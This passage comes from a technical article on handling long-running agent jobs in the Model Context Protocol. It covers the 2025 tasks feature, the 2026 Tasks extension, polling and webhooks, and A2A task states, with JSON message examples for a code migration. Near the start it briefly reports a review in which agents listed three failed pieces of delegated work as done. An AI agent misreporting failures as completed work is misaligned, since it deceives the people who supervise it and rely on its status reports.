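Hunt and colleagues accept that durable engines solve the problem of waiting. They object that someone has to define the steps before the work starts, while an agent may discover halfway through that it needs a browser or that one step has become forty. This objection is weak for the migration, whose steps are known in advance, but stronger for open-ended research.

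An outside system can also fail or report a misleading status. OpenAI's *Responses API errors when using background mode* (2026) records a disruption on 13 March 2026 that the company resolved the same day. In the forum thread *Background mode requests stuck in ‘in_progress’ for 30+ minutes*, a developer described requests that showed `in_progress` for more than half an hour, though they normally took two or three minutes. The time of the last completed step would have been more useful to a supervisor than the `in_progress` status.

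A final status can be wrong too, especially if an agent sets it. Hunt and colleagues reviewed 16 real pieces of work that agents had delegated through Corvic's board. Three had failed, and the board listed all three as done. The migration's result tool should therefore return the test results for each repository along with the status.

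## The task feature MCP added in November 2025

If a server exposes its jobs through ordinary tools, the migration has a record that outlives the connection, but a host can't poll that record unless someone has programmed it for that server. On 20 October 2025, Bansal and Chang proposed putting the record into MCP itself. The server would keep a task for each long piece of work, and any host could check the task and collect its result with the same few messages. The maintainers included a modified version in the 25 November revision of MCP, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists it among the major changes.

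### A record the host can poll

The case for tasks is that the host's own code can poll for status in a loop, so the model doesn't have to. Models had proved unreliable at polling through status tools, and the host can't know whether a model will make the calls in the order a given server expects.

Bansal and Chang wanted SDK developers to write this loop once. The SDK could then run it inside the ordinary function for calling a tool, so an application written for short calls would not have to change. As an alternative, some of Amazon's large business customers were considering a webhook-based notification system outside MCP, because their hosts could not monitor what the tools were doing.

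According to the proposal, tasks would not fully solve all six cases it collected. They fully covered the code migrations and also covered the deep-research tool, except for alerting the model, which the proposal left to the host. The test platform would gain polling but no partial results. The life-sciences customers wanted push notifications for analyses that run for hours, but the proposal offered only a base for adding them later.

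### The designs they rejected

An earlier version of the proposal applied only to tools. Each tool would have had an `invocationMode` field to declare whether it ran synchronously, asynchronously or either way. Bansal and Chang dropped this version because other requests can also be slow, such as reading a resource (data that a server offers to the host, like a file) or asking a user a question. They expected a separate mechanism for each kind of request to fragment the protocol. Servers would also have had to filter their tool lists according to what each client supported. They instead proposed a task that could attach to any request, which seemed simpler.

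The maintainers also considered building on resources. A tool could return a link to a status resource, and the client could subscribe to it to learn when the work finished. Servers could already do this, but hosts normally treat resources as content for the model to read. Nothing would have marked the status resource as something for the host to poll, or matched it to the call that created it. Each server would have handled this differently, which was already the problem with status tools. The maintainers could have standardised the markings, but resources with polling intervals, retention periods and states would have been effectively the same as tasks.

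The released feature weakened the argument against the tool-only design. It covered three kinds of request, and tool calls were the only kind a client could send to a server. It also brought back a per-tool setting that closely resembled `invocationMode`.

### What changed before the release

The proposal's page has the status "Final" but still describes the draft, so a developer who builds from it will get several messages wrong. The Model Context Protocol specification of 25 November 2025 differs on these points:

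| | Draft | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Task ID | The client creates it | The side that does the work creates it |
| Asking for a task | An entry in the request's metadata | A `task` field in the request's parameters |
| First reply | A notification that the task exists; the original request stays open | An immediate response that contains the task |
| States | Seven, including `submitted` and `unknown` | Five |
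| Retention period | Starts when the task ends | Starts when the task begins |
| `tasks/result` before the end | Returns an error | Waits until the end |
| Tool reports an error | Task counts as `completed` | Task counts as `failed` |
| Stopping a task | The general cancellation notification | A new `tasks/cancel` request |

The release also dropped the draft's `tasks/delete` request.

Under the draft, a client could request a task by adding metadata to its request, without knowing whether the server supported tasks. If the server didn't, it would ignore the metadata and answer normally. Otherwise, it would send a notification, and the client would begin polling while the original request stayed open, then use whichever result came first. This depended on the notification arriving, but some HTTP setups couldn't deliver it because they didn't support streams.

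In the release, the server responded immediately with an ID it had generated. That removed the need for the notification, although a client that lost this response would not know the ID. Bansal and Chang had argued against an immediate response, partly because progress notifications were supposed to stop once a request had its response. As an exception to that rule, the release kept the progress token valid for the life of the task.

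After the `submitted` status was removed, a migration waiting in a queue and one rewriting files both had the status `working`. A server could explain the difference in a free-text status message, but a program can't rely on the message's wording. OpenAI's background mode has separate `queued` and `in_progress` statuses.

### Declaring support

A server that accepted tasks for tool calls declared `tasks.requests.tools.call` in the opening `initialize` exchange. Each tool then had its own setting, `execution.taskSupport`, which the client received with the rest of the tool's description in the reply to `tools/list`. Together they determined what happened to a call:

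| Declaration | Client asks for a task | Client makes a plain call |
|---|---|---|
| Server declares no tasks for tool calls | Server ignores the `task` field and runs the tool normally | Normal result |
| Tool setting absent or `forbidden` | Server should return an error | Normal result |
| Tool setting `optional` | Task | Normal result |
| Tool setting `required` | Task | Server must return an error |

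Bansal and Chang had wanted hosts to know what type of call they were making, but in practice the setting could indicate little about how long a tool takes. According to *MCP Tasks*, Model Context Protocol's documentation for the C# SDK, the SDK automatically marked any tool written as an asynchronous method as `optional`. C# programmers also write asynchronous methods for many quick operations, such as a short database query.

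### The migration as a task

Suppose that the developer starts the migration in February 2026, on a server that lists `migrate_project` as `optional`. The client adds a `task` field to the call and asks the server to keep the task for 24 hours, which it gives in milliseconds:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 31,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "migrate_project",
    "arguments": { "project": "storefront" },
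    "task": { "ttl": 86400000 }
  }
}
```

The server creates the task and replies immediately:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 31,
  "result": {
    "task": {
      "taskId": "b7c1e0d4-52f6-4a39-9e1b-6d0f8a23c975",
      "status": "working",
      "statusMessage": "Analysing dependencies in 6 repositories",
      "createdAt": "2026-02-03T14:00:00Z",
      "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-02-03T14:00:00Z",
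      "ttl": 86400000,
      "pollInterval": 60000
    }
  }
}
```

The server has now responded to request 31, although the migration has barely begun. It has accepted the 24-hour lifetime, which it could have changed, and suggests that the client check once a minute. The lifetime runs from the task's creation, and when it ends, the server may delete the task even if the work is still going on. The sample configuration for the C# SDK has a default lifetime of one hour, so a client that didn't ask for longer could lose the record of a three-hour migration that was running normally.

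The host still has to give the model something in place of the tool's result. The server can include a message for this in the response's metadata, such as "The migration has started and will take about three hours." If it doesn't, the host can write its own. The specification offered this as provisional guidance that hosts were free to ignore.

The client then sends `tasks/get` with the task ID once a minute, and each reply contains the current record. Every task starts as `working`. It can move to `input_required` when the server needs something from the client, and back to `working` afterwards. From either state it can move to `completed`, `failed` or `cancelled`, which are final.

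After 20 minutes, the server finds that one repository depends on a retired image library, and it needs a decision from the developer. It changes the status to `input_required`. The client sees this on its next check, but the reply doesn't include the question. To receive it, the client calls `tasks/result`, the method for collecting a finished result, although no result exists yet. Over HTTP, the server can answer this call with a response stream, and it sends the question down the stream:

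```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": "question-1",
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "form",
    "message": "catalogue uses a retired image library. Replace it?",
    "requestedSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "replace": { "type": "boolean" } },
      "required": ["replace"]
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/related-task": {
        "taskId": "b7c1e0d4-52f6-4a39-9e1b-6d0f8a23c975"
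      }
    }
  }
}
```

The metadata at the end links the question to the migration, so if several jobs are running, the host can tell the developer which one the question came from. The developer agrees, the client sends the answer to the server, and the task returns to `working`.

Once the server has finished the last repository, it changes the status to `completed`. The answer to `tasks/result` is then the same one that a plain call would have produced, with the task ID added:

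```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 58,
  "result": {
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Migrated 6 repositories. Two tests fail in search."
      }
    ],
    "isError": false,
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/related-task": {
        "taskId": "b7c1e0d4-52f6-4a39-9e1b-6d0f8a23c975"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The task counts as completed despite the two failing tests, because the tool did not report an error. If it had set `isError` to true, the task would have ended as `failed`, and `tasks/result` would still have returned the tool's explanation.

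Two more methods were optional. A client could use `tasks/list` to page through the tasks it had access to, and `tasks/cancel` to have a task marked `cancelled`, even if the work carried on. A server could also send a notification when a task's status changed, but the client had to keep polling because the notification might never come.

### Why a client could host a task

Servers could still send requests to clients in this revision. Besides elicitation, they could use sampling, in which a server requests a response from the host's model. Both can be slow because the host may show the request to a person first.

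The Model Context Protocol specification therefore called the two sides "requestor" and "receiver", and let either the client or the server be the receiver, which hosts the task. If the developer had gone home before the question about the image library arrived, the client could have returned a task ID to the server. The server would then have polled the client until the developer replied. This works only while the client is running, so it would have failed with the laptop closed.

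The pull request that brought Bansal and Chang's proposal to the Python SDK tests all four combinations of plain and task-based tool calls with plain and task-based questions. The exchange is more involved when both are tasks, because the client waits on `tasks/result` for the migration while the server polls the client for the developer's answer.

### What "experimental" meant

Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) explains that tasks were part of the core protocol but not yet final. The maintainers considered long-running workflows hard to support at scale and wanted to see the design in real use before settling it. In the same release, they introduced extensions as a place for unproven features. *SEP-2663* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), which proposes the replacement, calls the 2025 feature a stopgap until the extension mechanism was ready.

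SDK developers treated tasks as experimental. The Python SDK put all its task functions under the name `experimental`, and developers had to call `call_tool_as_task` instead of the usual `call_tool` to create a task. Chang wrote the TypeScript version under the GitHub name LucaButBoring (2025), and a reviewer merged it two days after the release. Its ordinary `callTool` function couldn't run tasks either, so it worked with tools marked `optional` but not with those marked `required`. An existing application therefore couldn't use tasks after an SDK upgrade until its developers rewrote the calls. Until then, it couldn't call any tool for which a server required tasks.

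On release day, the same reviewer tested the two SDKs against each other and found one cross-language pairing that failed until he made two small changes.

The specification called tasks "durable state machines" but left durability to the server's developers. The C# documentation warns that if the server process stops, the in-memory store loses every task and the work stops too. It recommends a database for the records and an outside job system for work that has to survive a crash. A reviewer of LucaButBoring's code pointed out that even a persistent store could leave a task with a misleading status. If the server restarted while waiting for a user's answer, the stored task would stay in `input_required` until someone intervened, because the code waiting for the answer would no longer exist. With an in-memory store, the client would at least learn that the task was gone.

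### A handshake that needed the tool list

Chang was an author of both proposals, so the main criticism of the feature comes from one of its designers. Chang and McCaffrey call the handshake fragile. A client had to send `tools/list` to learn a tool's setting before it could call the tool correctly. If it added a `task` field to every call, some calls could fail, because a tool with no setting counted as `forbidden`. A `required` tool, however, would reject any call without the field.

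Most hosts fetch the tool list anyway, because the model needs it to choose a tool. The rule caused more trouble for a script that calls one known tool directly, or for a client whose saved copy of the list was out of date. The draft had avoided this problem by letting servers ignore a request for a task, but then a client could not be sure in advance that it would get one, which matters for a three-hour job.

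### A result call that had to open early

Chang and McCaffrey describe `tasks/result` as "a blocking trap". In the migration, the client calls it after 20 minutes to receive the question about the image library. The developer answers within a minute, but the call doesn't return until the migration ends, 2 hours and 40 minutes after it began. The client therefore keeps a connection open for most of the job, which the task was supposed to avoid.

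This followed from the decision to answer the original request immediately. In the draft, that request stayed open, so the server could send its questions on the same stream. In the release, the stream usually closed with the first response, and `tasks/result` had to provide another. The specification only recommended calling `tasks/result` early, but the SDKs made it necessary. The TypeScript server put each question in a queue and sent it when the client called `tasks/result`. According to a note in the Python pull request, a client that only polls will never receive the question.

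The Model Context Protocol specification let a client limit this problem by disconnecting from the stream at any time. One of its diagrams shows a client closing the stream after the user answers and going back to polling. The client would then need to call `tasks/result` again to receive the next question. Over stdio, the waiting call adds little overhead because all messages share one channel. But a remote server had to be able to hold a stream open while the user decided how to answer, and Chang and McCaffrey report that many client and server developers did not want to build that.

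By then the maintainers were also changing the rules the feature depended on. A separate proposal, SEP-2260, barred servers from sending requests unrelated to a request from the client. Servers could no longer poll clients, so client-hosted tasks became impossible. The change also removed the reason for holding `tasks/result` open. According to FastMCP's *background tasks*, design notes for a framework for building MCP servers, the maintainers merged the replacement on 15 May 2026, less than six months after the original release.

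## The 2026 redesign of MCP tasks around polling

The redesign keeps the task record and polling loop of the first version. It drops the blocking result call, and clients no longer request a task. It has three methods: `tasks/get` reads a task, `tasks/update` sends input the server has requested, and `tasks/cancel` requests cancellation. Servers can also send status notifications to subscribed clients, but polling is the default.

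### Why tasks left the core

An MCP extension has its own identifier, repository and release schedule, and applies only when both client and server declare it. The identifier for tasks is `io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks`. Chang and McCaffrey wanted to improve tasks based on real use without waiting for each revision of the whole protocol. They intend to return tasks to the core once the extension is stable and widely adopted, and the Model Context Protocol roadmap of August 2026 includes that step.

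The software company Arcade objects that clients don't have to implement extensions. For example, a developer who builds an email tool that previews each draft may hear from users whose client can't show the preview. This objection is weak for tasks, because they were already optional in November 2025.

The work of migrating is a better objection. The maintainers deprecated sampling in the July 2026 revision but promised that it would keep working for at least twelve months. They made no such promise for the experimental task methods. According to the Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate, anyone who had built on those methods would have to move to the new design.

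### What the loss of sessions changed

The client declares support for tasks on every request where it is willing to receive a task, because there is no opening exchange in which to declare its features.

Since servers can no longer send requests, they have to include any question for the user in a reply to a client request. The redesign uses the reply to `tasks/get` for this. Chang and McCaffrey removed `tasks/list` because a server without sessions often can't tell which tasks belong to which caller.

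Although the protocol is stateless, something still has to store each task, and every later request about the task has to reach that record. Over HTTP, the client must therefore put the task ID in the `Mcp-Name` header so that a load balancer can send the request to the copy of the server that holds the task. Chang and McCaffrey expect most servers to need this routing to work correctly. The alternative is a store that all copies share. An operator who adopts tasks gives up some of the simplicity that the stateless core was meant to provide, because a plain round-robin load balancer is enough only with a shared store.

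### The case for letting the server decide

The client now only declares that it can handle a task, and the server decides for each call whether to create one. The client cannot state a preference.

Chang and McCaffrey mainly argue that this removes the fragile handshake, because a client can attach the same declaration to every call without fetching the tool list first. They also wanted tasks to become the normal way to handle any long-running operation, instead of a special mode alongside ordinary calls.

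An earlier proposal would have kept the client's request for a task and let the server return an ordinary result when the work finished quickly. That would not have broken existing software. Chang and McCaffrey preferred the larger change because tasks were still experimental and the maintainers were already redesigning the protocol around stateless requests. Stateless requests did not require this change, since a client could have kept sending a `task` field with each call.

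The server is usually better placed to decide whether a call should become a task. For example, it can reply at once if `migrate_project` finds the project already up to date, or create a task if six repositories need rewriting. But the server may follow a default setting instead. The C# SDK's automatic mode turns every tool call into a task when the client declares support, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation for the SDK's second version. Even a quick lookup then requires a write to the task store and at least one poll. To choose for each call, developers have to write a lower-level handler.

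The drawback is that a client can't require the server to create a task. A server that never creates one still complies with the extension, so a host that sends the migration may get either a task ID or a connection that stays open for three hours. The host may have information the server lacks, such as that its user is about to close the laptop. An optional hint that servers could ignore would have let the host convey this without bringing back the old handshake.

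A client can refuse tasks by leaving out the declaration, and the server must then not return a task, even if the client declared support earlier. If the tool can only run as a task, the server returns error `-32021`, which names the missing extension. The proposal used `-32003`, and some copies of the extension's specification still show it, but the Model Context Protocol changelog gives `-32021` for the final revision.

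### Starting the migration

Suppose that the developer starts the migration in September 2026. The client sends an ordinary tool call with the declaration in its metadata:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 71,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "migrate_project",
    "arguments": { "project": "storefront" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
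      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": { "form": {} },
        "extensions": { "io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks": {} }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The server decides that the job needs a task and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 71,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "task",
    "taskId": "3f9a6c1e-8d27-4b50-a6e3-71c4d90b2f18",
    "status": "working",
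    "statusMessage": "Analysing dependencies in 6 repositories",
    "createdAt": "2026-09-08T14:00:00Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-09-08T14:00:00Z",
    "ttlMs": 86400000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 60000
  }
}
```

The client has to read `resultType` first. If the value is `complete`, the reply contains the tool's result. If it is `task`, the reply contains a task and the client should start polling.

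A third value, `input_required`, means the server needs an answer before it can continue with the call. For example, a server that needs to know which runtime version to migrate to returns that question, and the client resends the original call with the answer attached. MCP calls this exchange a multi round-trip request. It works for any tool call and involves no task. Chang and McCaffrey recommend that servers settle all such questions before creating a task.

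The server must not send the task ID until a `tasks/get` request with that ID would find the task. Some databases take a moment to copy a new record to all their machines, so a server using one has to wait. Otherwise, a client that polled immediately might get a "not found" error and be unable to tell whether the server had lost the task or had not finished creating it. The wait makes the first reply slower on some systems, but clients need no special code for the first few seconds.

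The proposal calls a task that meets this rule "durably created", but the rule requires only that the client can find the task. Even an in-memory store, which loses its tasks when it restarts, can meet it.

### Polling with `tasks/get`

As in the first version, the client polls with `tasks/get`. Once the job has finished, the reply now includes the tool's result, so the client doesn't need a separate call to collect it. The client can repeat the request any number of times, because reading a task never changes it.

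Earlier drafts of the redesign let the client put its answers to the server's questions in the `tasks/get` request, which saved a message. But if the reply got lost, the client would retry the read and submit its answers a second time. Chang and McCaffrey moved the answers to `tasks/update`, which adds one exchange for each round of questions. They also point out that caches and proxies can store or replay a request that only reads.

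The reply to `tasks/get` always has a `resultType` of `complete`, even when the job is only half finished. The value means that the reply is complete, and the client has to check `status` for the state of the job. The two fields are easy to confuse, and some of the proposal's own examples are wrong: two show `task` where its rules require `complete`.

`pollIntervalMs` is how many milliseconds the server suggests the client wait between checks. Clients should follow it, and servers may limit those that poll more often. The migration would need 2,160 requests at 5,000 milliseconds, the value in the proposal's examples, instead of 180 at one minute. With the one-minute interval, however, the developer may learn of a question or a result up to a minute late. A server can change the interval during the job, for example by suggesting five minutes while a long test suite runs and ten seconds near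 the end.

Unlike the 2025 version, the extension doesn't support progress notifications for tasks. The server has to describe its progress in `statusMessage`, and a host can't reliably draw a progress bar from free text.

### Asking for approval partway through

After 40 minutes, the server reaches the `payments` repository and finds that the migration will change three database tables. It sets the status to `input_required` and waits. The client's next `tasks/get` returns this:

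```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 112,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "taskId": "3f9a6c1e-8d27-4b50-a6e3-71c4d90b2f18",
    "status": "input_required",
    "statusMessage": "Waiting for approval to change the payments database",
    "createdAt": "2026-09-08T14:00:00Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-09-08T14:40:12Z",
    "ttlMs": 86400000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 60000,
    "inputRequests": {
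      "approve-payments-tables": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Migrating payments changes 3 database tables. Continue?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "approve": { "type": "boolean" } },
            "required": ["approve"]
          }
        }
      }
    }
  }
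}
```

`inputRequests` contains every question the server is waiting on, each under a key the server chose. This example has one question, under the key `approve-payments-tables`. The host shows the developer the message and a yes-or-no field. It must apply the same safeguards to this question as to one from an ordinary call because, as Chang and McCaffrey write, a task "is not a higher-trust channel".

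The developer reads the list of tables and approves the change five minutes later. The client sends the answer under the same key:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 118,
  "method": "tasks/update",
  "params": {
    "taskId": "3f9a6c1e-8d27-4b50-a6e3-71c4d90b2f18",
    "inputResponses": {
      "approve-payments-tables": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "approve": true }
      }
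    }
  }
}
```

An `action` value of `accept` means the developer submitted the form. The decision is in `approve`, so a server that checked only `action` would change the tables even if the developer had answered no.

The server acknowledges the update with an empty result, moves the task back to `working` and continues with `payments`. Unlike in the 2025 version, no connection has to stay open for the question. The answer can also reach a different copy of the server than the one that sent the question. The C# documentation warns that the receiving copy must then notify the one running the job, or the tool will keep waiting.

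If the server sends several questions, the client can return the answers one at a time. The task stays in `input_required` until the last answer arrives, according to the MCP specification for the extension. If the developer has closed the laptop, the host can't show the questions, and the migration waits.

Some clients may declare support for tasks but have no way to show a question. The core rules forbid a server from relying on a feature the client has not declared, according to modelcontextprotocol.info's *MCP Clients*. The C# SDK nevertheless skips its usual check for elicitation support inside a task. It treats the tasks declaration as sufficient and leaves the client to reject any question it can't handle.

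### Request keys and repeated questions

Each `tasks/get` reply is a snapshot, so it repeats every question that is still open. In the five minutes before the developer answers, the client receives the `payments` question six times. Clients should keep a list of the keys they have already shown so that they don't open a new dialog each time a question is repeated.

They also need that list after the developer answers. The server may acknowledge `tasks/update` before it changes the task's status, so the next poll can return the same question. Without the list, the host would ask the developer to approve the same change twice. The second answer would probably have no effect, because servers should ignore answers to questions that are no longer open. A developer who changed their mind and answered no the second time might believe they had stopped a change the server was already making.

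For the list to be reliable, each key must be unique for the life of the task, and the server must never reuse it for a different question. If the server later needs approval to change a fourth table, it must choose a new key. Otherwise, the client would treat the question as a repeat and never show it. Because each answer includes its question's key, a client that doesn't receive the acknowledgement can resend `tasks/update` with little risk.

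The C# SDK does this bookkeeping automatically. It also handles servers that stay in `input_required` after the client has answered everything. By default, it gives up and tries to cancel the task after 60 consecutive polls without a new question. That takes about an hour at the migration's one-minute polling interval, but only a minute at a one-second interval, where a server that is slow to process an approval could lose a healthy job. The Model Context Protocol documentation advises developers to consider the polling interval when setting the limit.

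### When a completed task has failed

A server now marks a task `failed` only when the tool call ends in a JSON-RPC error, which reports a fault in handling the request itself. If the tool runs but reports its own error by setting `isError` to true in its result, the server marks the task `completed`.

Suppose the company's credentials have expired and the migration tool can't open any of the six repositories. It returns a message explaining this, with `isError` set to true. Under the 2026 rules the task ends as `completed`, whereas under the 2025 rules it would have ended as `failed`. A monitoring script that counts failed tasks would therefore report fewer failures after an upgrade, even if the tools worked no better than before.

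Chang and McCaffrey chose this rule so that a task would return exactly what an ordinary call would have returned. In an ordinary call, a tool error is part of the result, so the model can read it and try something else. A JSON-RPC error goes to the client's code instead. The C# client likewise returns the result of a completed task, including any tool error, and raises an exception if the task failed or was cancelled.

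Whether a task counts as `failed` or `completed` depends partly on how the developer writes the tool. The proposal's example of a failed task is one that hit an outside service's rate limit. A tool could also catch that error and report it with `isError`, and the task would then count as `completed`. Anyone supervising the migration therefore has to read the result as well as the status.

### Two incompatible versions

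The two versions share the name "tasks" and several method names, but software written for one doesn't work with the other.

| | November 2025 | July 2026 extension |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring support | Once per session, plus a setting on each tool | On each request |
| Who chooses to create a task | The client, where the tool allows it | The server |
| Requests that can become tasks | Tool calls, elicitation and sampling | Tool calls |
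| Server's questions | Sent while `tasks/result` is open | In the `tasks/get` reply |
| Final result | From `tasks/result` | In the `tasks/get` reply |
| Progress notifications | Yes | No |
| Tool reports an error | `failed` | `completed` |
| Time fields | `ttl`, `pollInterval` | `ttlMs`, `pollIntervalMs` |

Under the new revision, a server must ignore the old `task` field if a client adds it to a call. A client that calls `tasks/result` gets a "method not found" error. A server can support both versions by choosing between them according to each request's protocol revision. mcpkit's *Tasks v2 Migration* explains how to do this with the library, which Chang and McCaffrey cite as their reference implementation.

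The C# SDK has no such bridge. When an old client calls a new server, or a new client calls an old server, the request runs as an ordinary tool call. That is harmless for a short job, but the three-hour migration becomes a single call that will probably time out. Both sides have to upgrade before tasks work again.

Jobs running during an upgrade also need care. Chang and McCaffrey recommend that a server supporting both versions let older clients keep checking and cancelling the tasks they created earlier. But the new revision has no `tasks/result`, so a client that switches revisions mid-migration might see a task finish and have no way to collect the result. It is safer to let old tasks finish before switching.

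### Adoption by late 2026

Library developers were the first to adopt the extension. In July 2026, FastMCP's design notes stated that no SDK in any language had working code for it, and that the official TypeScript and Python SDKs contained only the message definitions and test data. The first claim overlooked mcpkit, but the description of the official SDKs was close to accurate. FastMCP then built its own package, `fastmcp-tasks`, which it labels experimental. The package's client polls in the background and returns the finished result from an ordinary tool call, so application code doesn't have to change.

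The official C# SDK now has a tasks package as well. Model Context Protocol's *Extensions* describes a general mechanism for adding new methods and result types in the second version of the Python SDK. Its built-in example, however, is a different extension, MCP Apps, which lets servers show interactive pages inside the host. For Elixir, FastestMCP's *Protocol Extensions* includes tasks among the extensions a server can declare.

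| Library | Support for the Tasks extension |
|---|---|
| mcpkit | Yes; can run alongside the 2025 version |
| FastMCP 4.0 | Yes, in an experimental package; polling only |
| MCP C# SDK, version 2 | Yes, in a separate package; polling only |
| FastestMCP | Yes, on connections that use the July 2026 revision |
| MCP Python SDK, version 2 | General extension mechanism |
| MCP TypeScript SDK | Message definitions only, as of July 2026 |

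*Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) includes real requests and responses from a demonstration server that created and completed one task and cancelled another. The completed task was a simulated report that took 30 seconds, so the example shows that the messages work but doesn't test the extension on a job lasting hours.

There is less evidence from production servers. In the Model Context Protocol release announcement, Amazon Web Services said it had contributed the Tasks extension and that its Bedrock AgentCore service supported the new stateless core. Microsoft and Figma also mentioned tasks favourably. None of these launch-day statements named a tool that customers could already run as a task.

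Hosts have been slower than libraries to adopt tasks. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix*, a community-maintained list, covered eleven clients, including ChatGPT, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Visual Studio Code. All eleven supported MCP Apps, and the matrix had no column for tasks. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) named MCP Apps and enterprise-managed authorisation as the extensions the company had shipped that year. It mentioned tasks only as part of the new protocol release.

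A host also has to support the July 2026 revision before it can use the extension. Zuplo's *MCP compatibility matrix* found that only 2 of 22 clients supported that revision, and both were developer tools (the Python SDK and the MCP Inspector, which is used to test servers). Some of these checks date from the end of July, and at least one host has added support since. On 26 October 2026, modelcontextprotocol.info connected Claude Code 2.1.292 to a test server that recorded what the client declared. Claude Code used the new revision and declared support for elicitation and roots (the folders a server may work in), but not for the Tasks extension.

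The test recorded only Claude Code's health check, which lists a server's tools without calling them. Since clients declare their features on each request, Claude Code could declare the extension when it calls a tool. If it doesn't, a server can't give it a task ID for the migration, and the call can last only as long as the developer's session. A server that has to work with every host therefore needs another way to run the migration, such as separate start, status and result tools.

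## Having the server call back

A host that polls a task has to keep checking whether the migration has finished. With push, the server sends a message when something changes. The message can go over a connection that the client keeps open, which works only while the client is awake, or to a webhook, which can be on a machine other than the developer's laptop.

### Polling and push in numbers

Polling the three-hour migration every 5 seconds takes 12 times as many requests as polling every minute, but it cuts the average delay in learning of a change from 30 seconds to 2.5 seconds.

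A client that polls a job of length *T* at intervals of *d* sends *T*/*d* requests. If changes happen at random moments between polls, the client learns of them *d*/2 late on average. Halving this delay means halving *d*, which doubles the number of requests.

Push avoids this trade-off. If the migration pauses once for approval, its status changes three times after the start, first to `input_required`, then back to `working`, and then to `completed`. The client registers its webhook with one request, the server sends three messages, and the client fetches the result with one more request.

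| Method | Requests in three hours | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Poll every 5 seconds | 2,160 | 2.5 seconds |
| Poll every minute | 180 | 30 seconds |
| Poll every 15 minutes | 12 | 7.5 minutes |
| Webhook | 5 | Delivery time |
| Webhook, plus a poll every 15 minutes | 17 | Delivery time, unless a message gets lost |

Reducing the number of requests hardly matters for one migration, because a status request is small and no model has to read the reply. With 1,000 migrations running at once, the server would receive 200 status requests a second if clients polled every 5 seconds, or about 17 a second if they polled every minute. With webhooks, the total would be about one request every two seconds. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November, describes client-side polling as expensive and makes push delivery a priority.

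Push reduces traffic only if changes are less frequent than polls. If the server sent a message for each of several thousand files it rewrote, polling once a minute would take fewer requests, since each poll returns only the current state and skips the changes in between.

An occasional poll also shortens the delay caused by lost messages. Suppose one message in 100 never arrives and the client polls every 15 minutes as a backup. The client learns of the lost changes 7.5 minutes late on average, which adds 4.5 seconds to the average delay over all changes. To get an average delay of 4.5 seconds by polling alone, the client would have to poll every nine seconds and send 1,200 requests.

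### Waking the agent only when something happens

A client has to be running to poll. With a webhook, the program that handles the result can shut down completely until the arriving message starts it again. A2A's *Streaming and Asynchronous Operations for Long-Running Tasks* recommends push for jobs that last hours or days, for mobile apps, and for serverless functions, which a cloud provider runs only when a request arrives.

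In October 2026, the web-hosting company Netlify began letting ChatGPT subscribe to successful deployments, failed builds and form submissions. Firerun's *Netlify Events Can Now Trigger ChatGPT Automations* (2026) suggests starting with failed builds, because ChatGPT can summarise what went wrong as soon as a build breaks. Without the subscription, the user would have to look at the dashboard or schedule regular checks.

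In the migration, the server needs approval for the `payments` database just as the developer leaves for home. If only the laptop is polling, the developer won't see the request until they open the laptop again, perhaps the next morning. If the server sends a webhook to an always-on service, the service can alert the developer's phone, and the migration can resume within minutes.

Part of this benefit comes from moving the client off the laptop and onto an always-on service, which could poll instead. Push lets that service sleep between messages, which matters most when it is waiting for thousands of jobs or for an event that may never happen.

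### Tasks between agents in A2A

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 for work that one agent hands to another. The developer's agent could use it to give the whole migration to a specialist agent run by another company. The A2A specification's design principles include "Async First", meaning the protocol should suit very long tasks and work that involves people. Another principle, opaque execution, lets agents cooperate without revealing their internal plans or tools.

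In the A2A specification, the task is the basic unit of work. The client sends a message, and the other agent either answers directly or creates a task with a unique ID. The agent delivers any output, such as a report or a set of files, as artifacts attached to the task.

A2A changed many of its names in version 1.0. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, lists them for readers who learned the protocol from 2025 articles. The method `message/send` became `SendMessage`, for example, and the state `submitted` became `TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED`. The states in version 1.0 correspond roughly to those of MCP's July 2026 Tasks extension:

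| A2A state, without the `TASK_STATE_` prefix | Meaning | Nearest MCP status |
|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | The agent has acknowledged the task | `working` |
| `WORKING` | The agent is processing it | `working` |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | The agent needs information | `input_required` |
| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | The agent needs authorisation or credentials | `input_required` |
| `COMPLETED` | The work finished | `completed` |
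| `FAILED` | The work failed | `failed` |
| `CANCELED` | The agent cancelled the task | `cancelled` |
| `REJECTED` | The agent declined the task | None; the server can return an error |

The last four are final. Unlike MCP, A2A kept `SUBMITTED`, so a program can tell a queued migration from a running one.

A client can follow a task by polling with `GetTask`, or by starting the work with `SendStreamingMessage` and receiving updates on a stream. If that stream breaks, `SubscribeToTask` opens another one for the same task, beginning with its current state. *Subscribe to task events (A2A REST)*, from the healthcare AI company Corti, shows such a stream reporting a completed task. If the task doesn't exist, the service returns a "not found" error.

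The HTTP method for this call varies between libraries. Corti's examples use POST, while General Intelligence Systems' *Protocol Operations*, the guide to a Ruby library, lists it as a GET.

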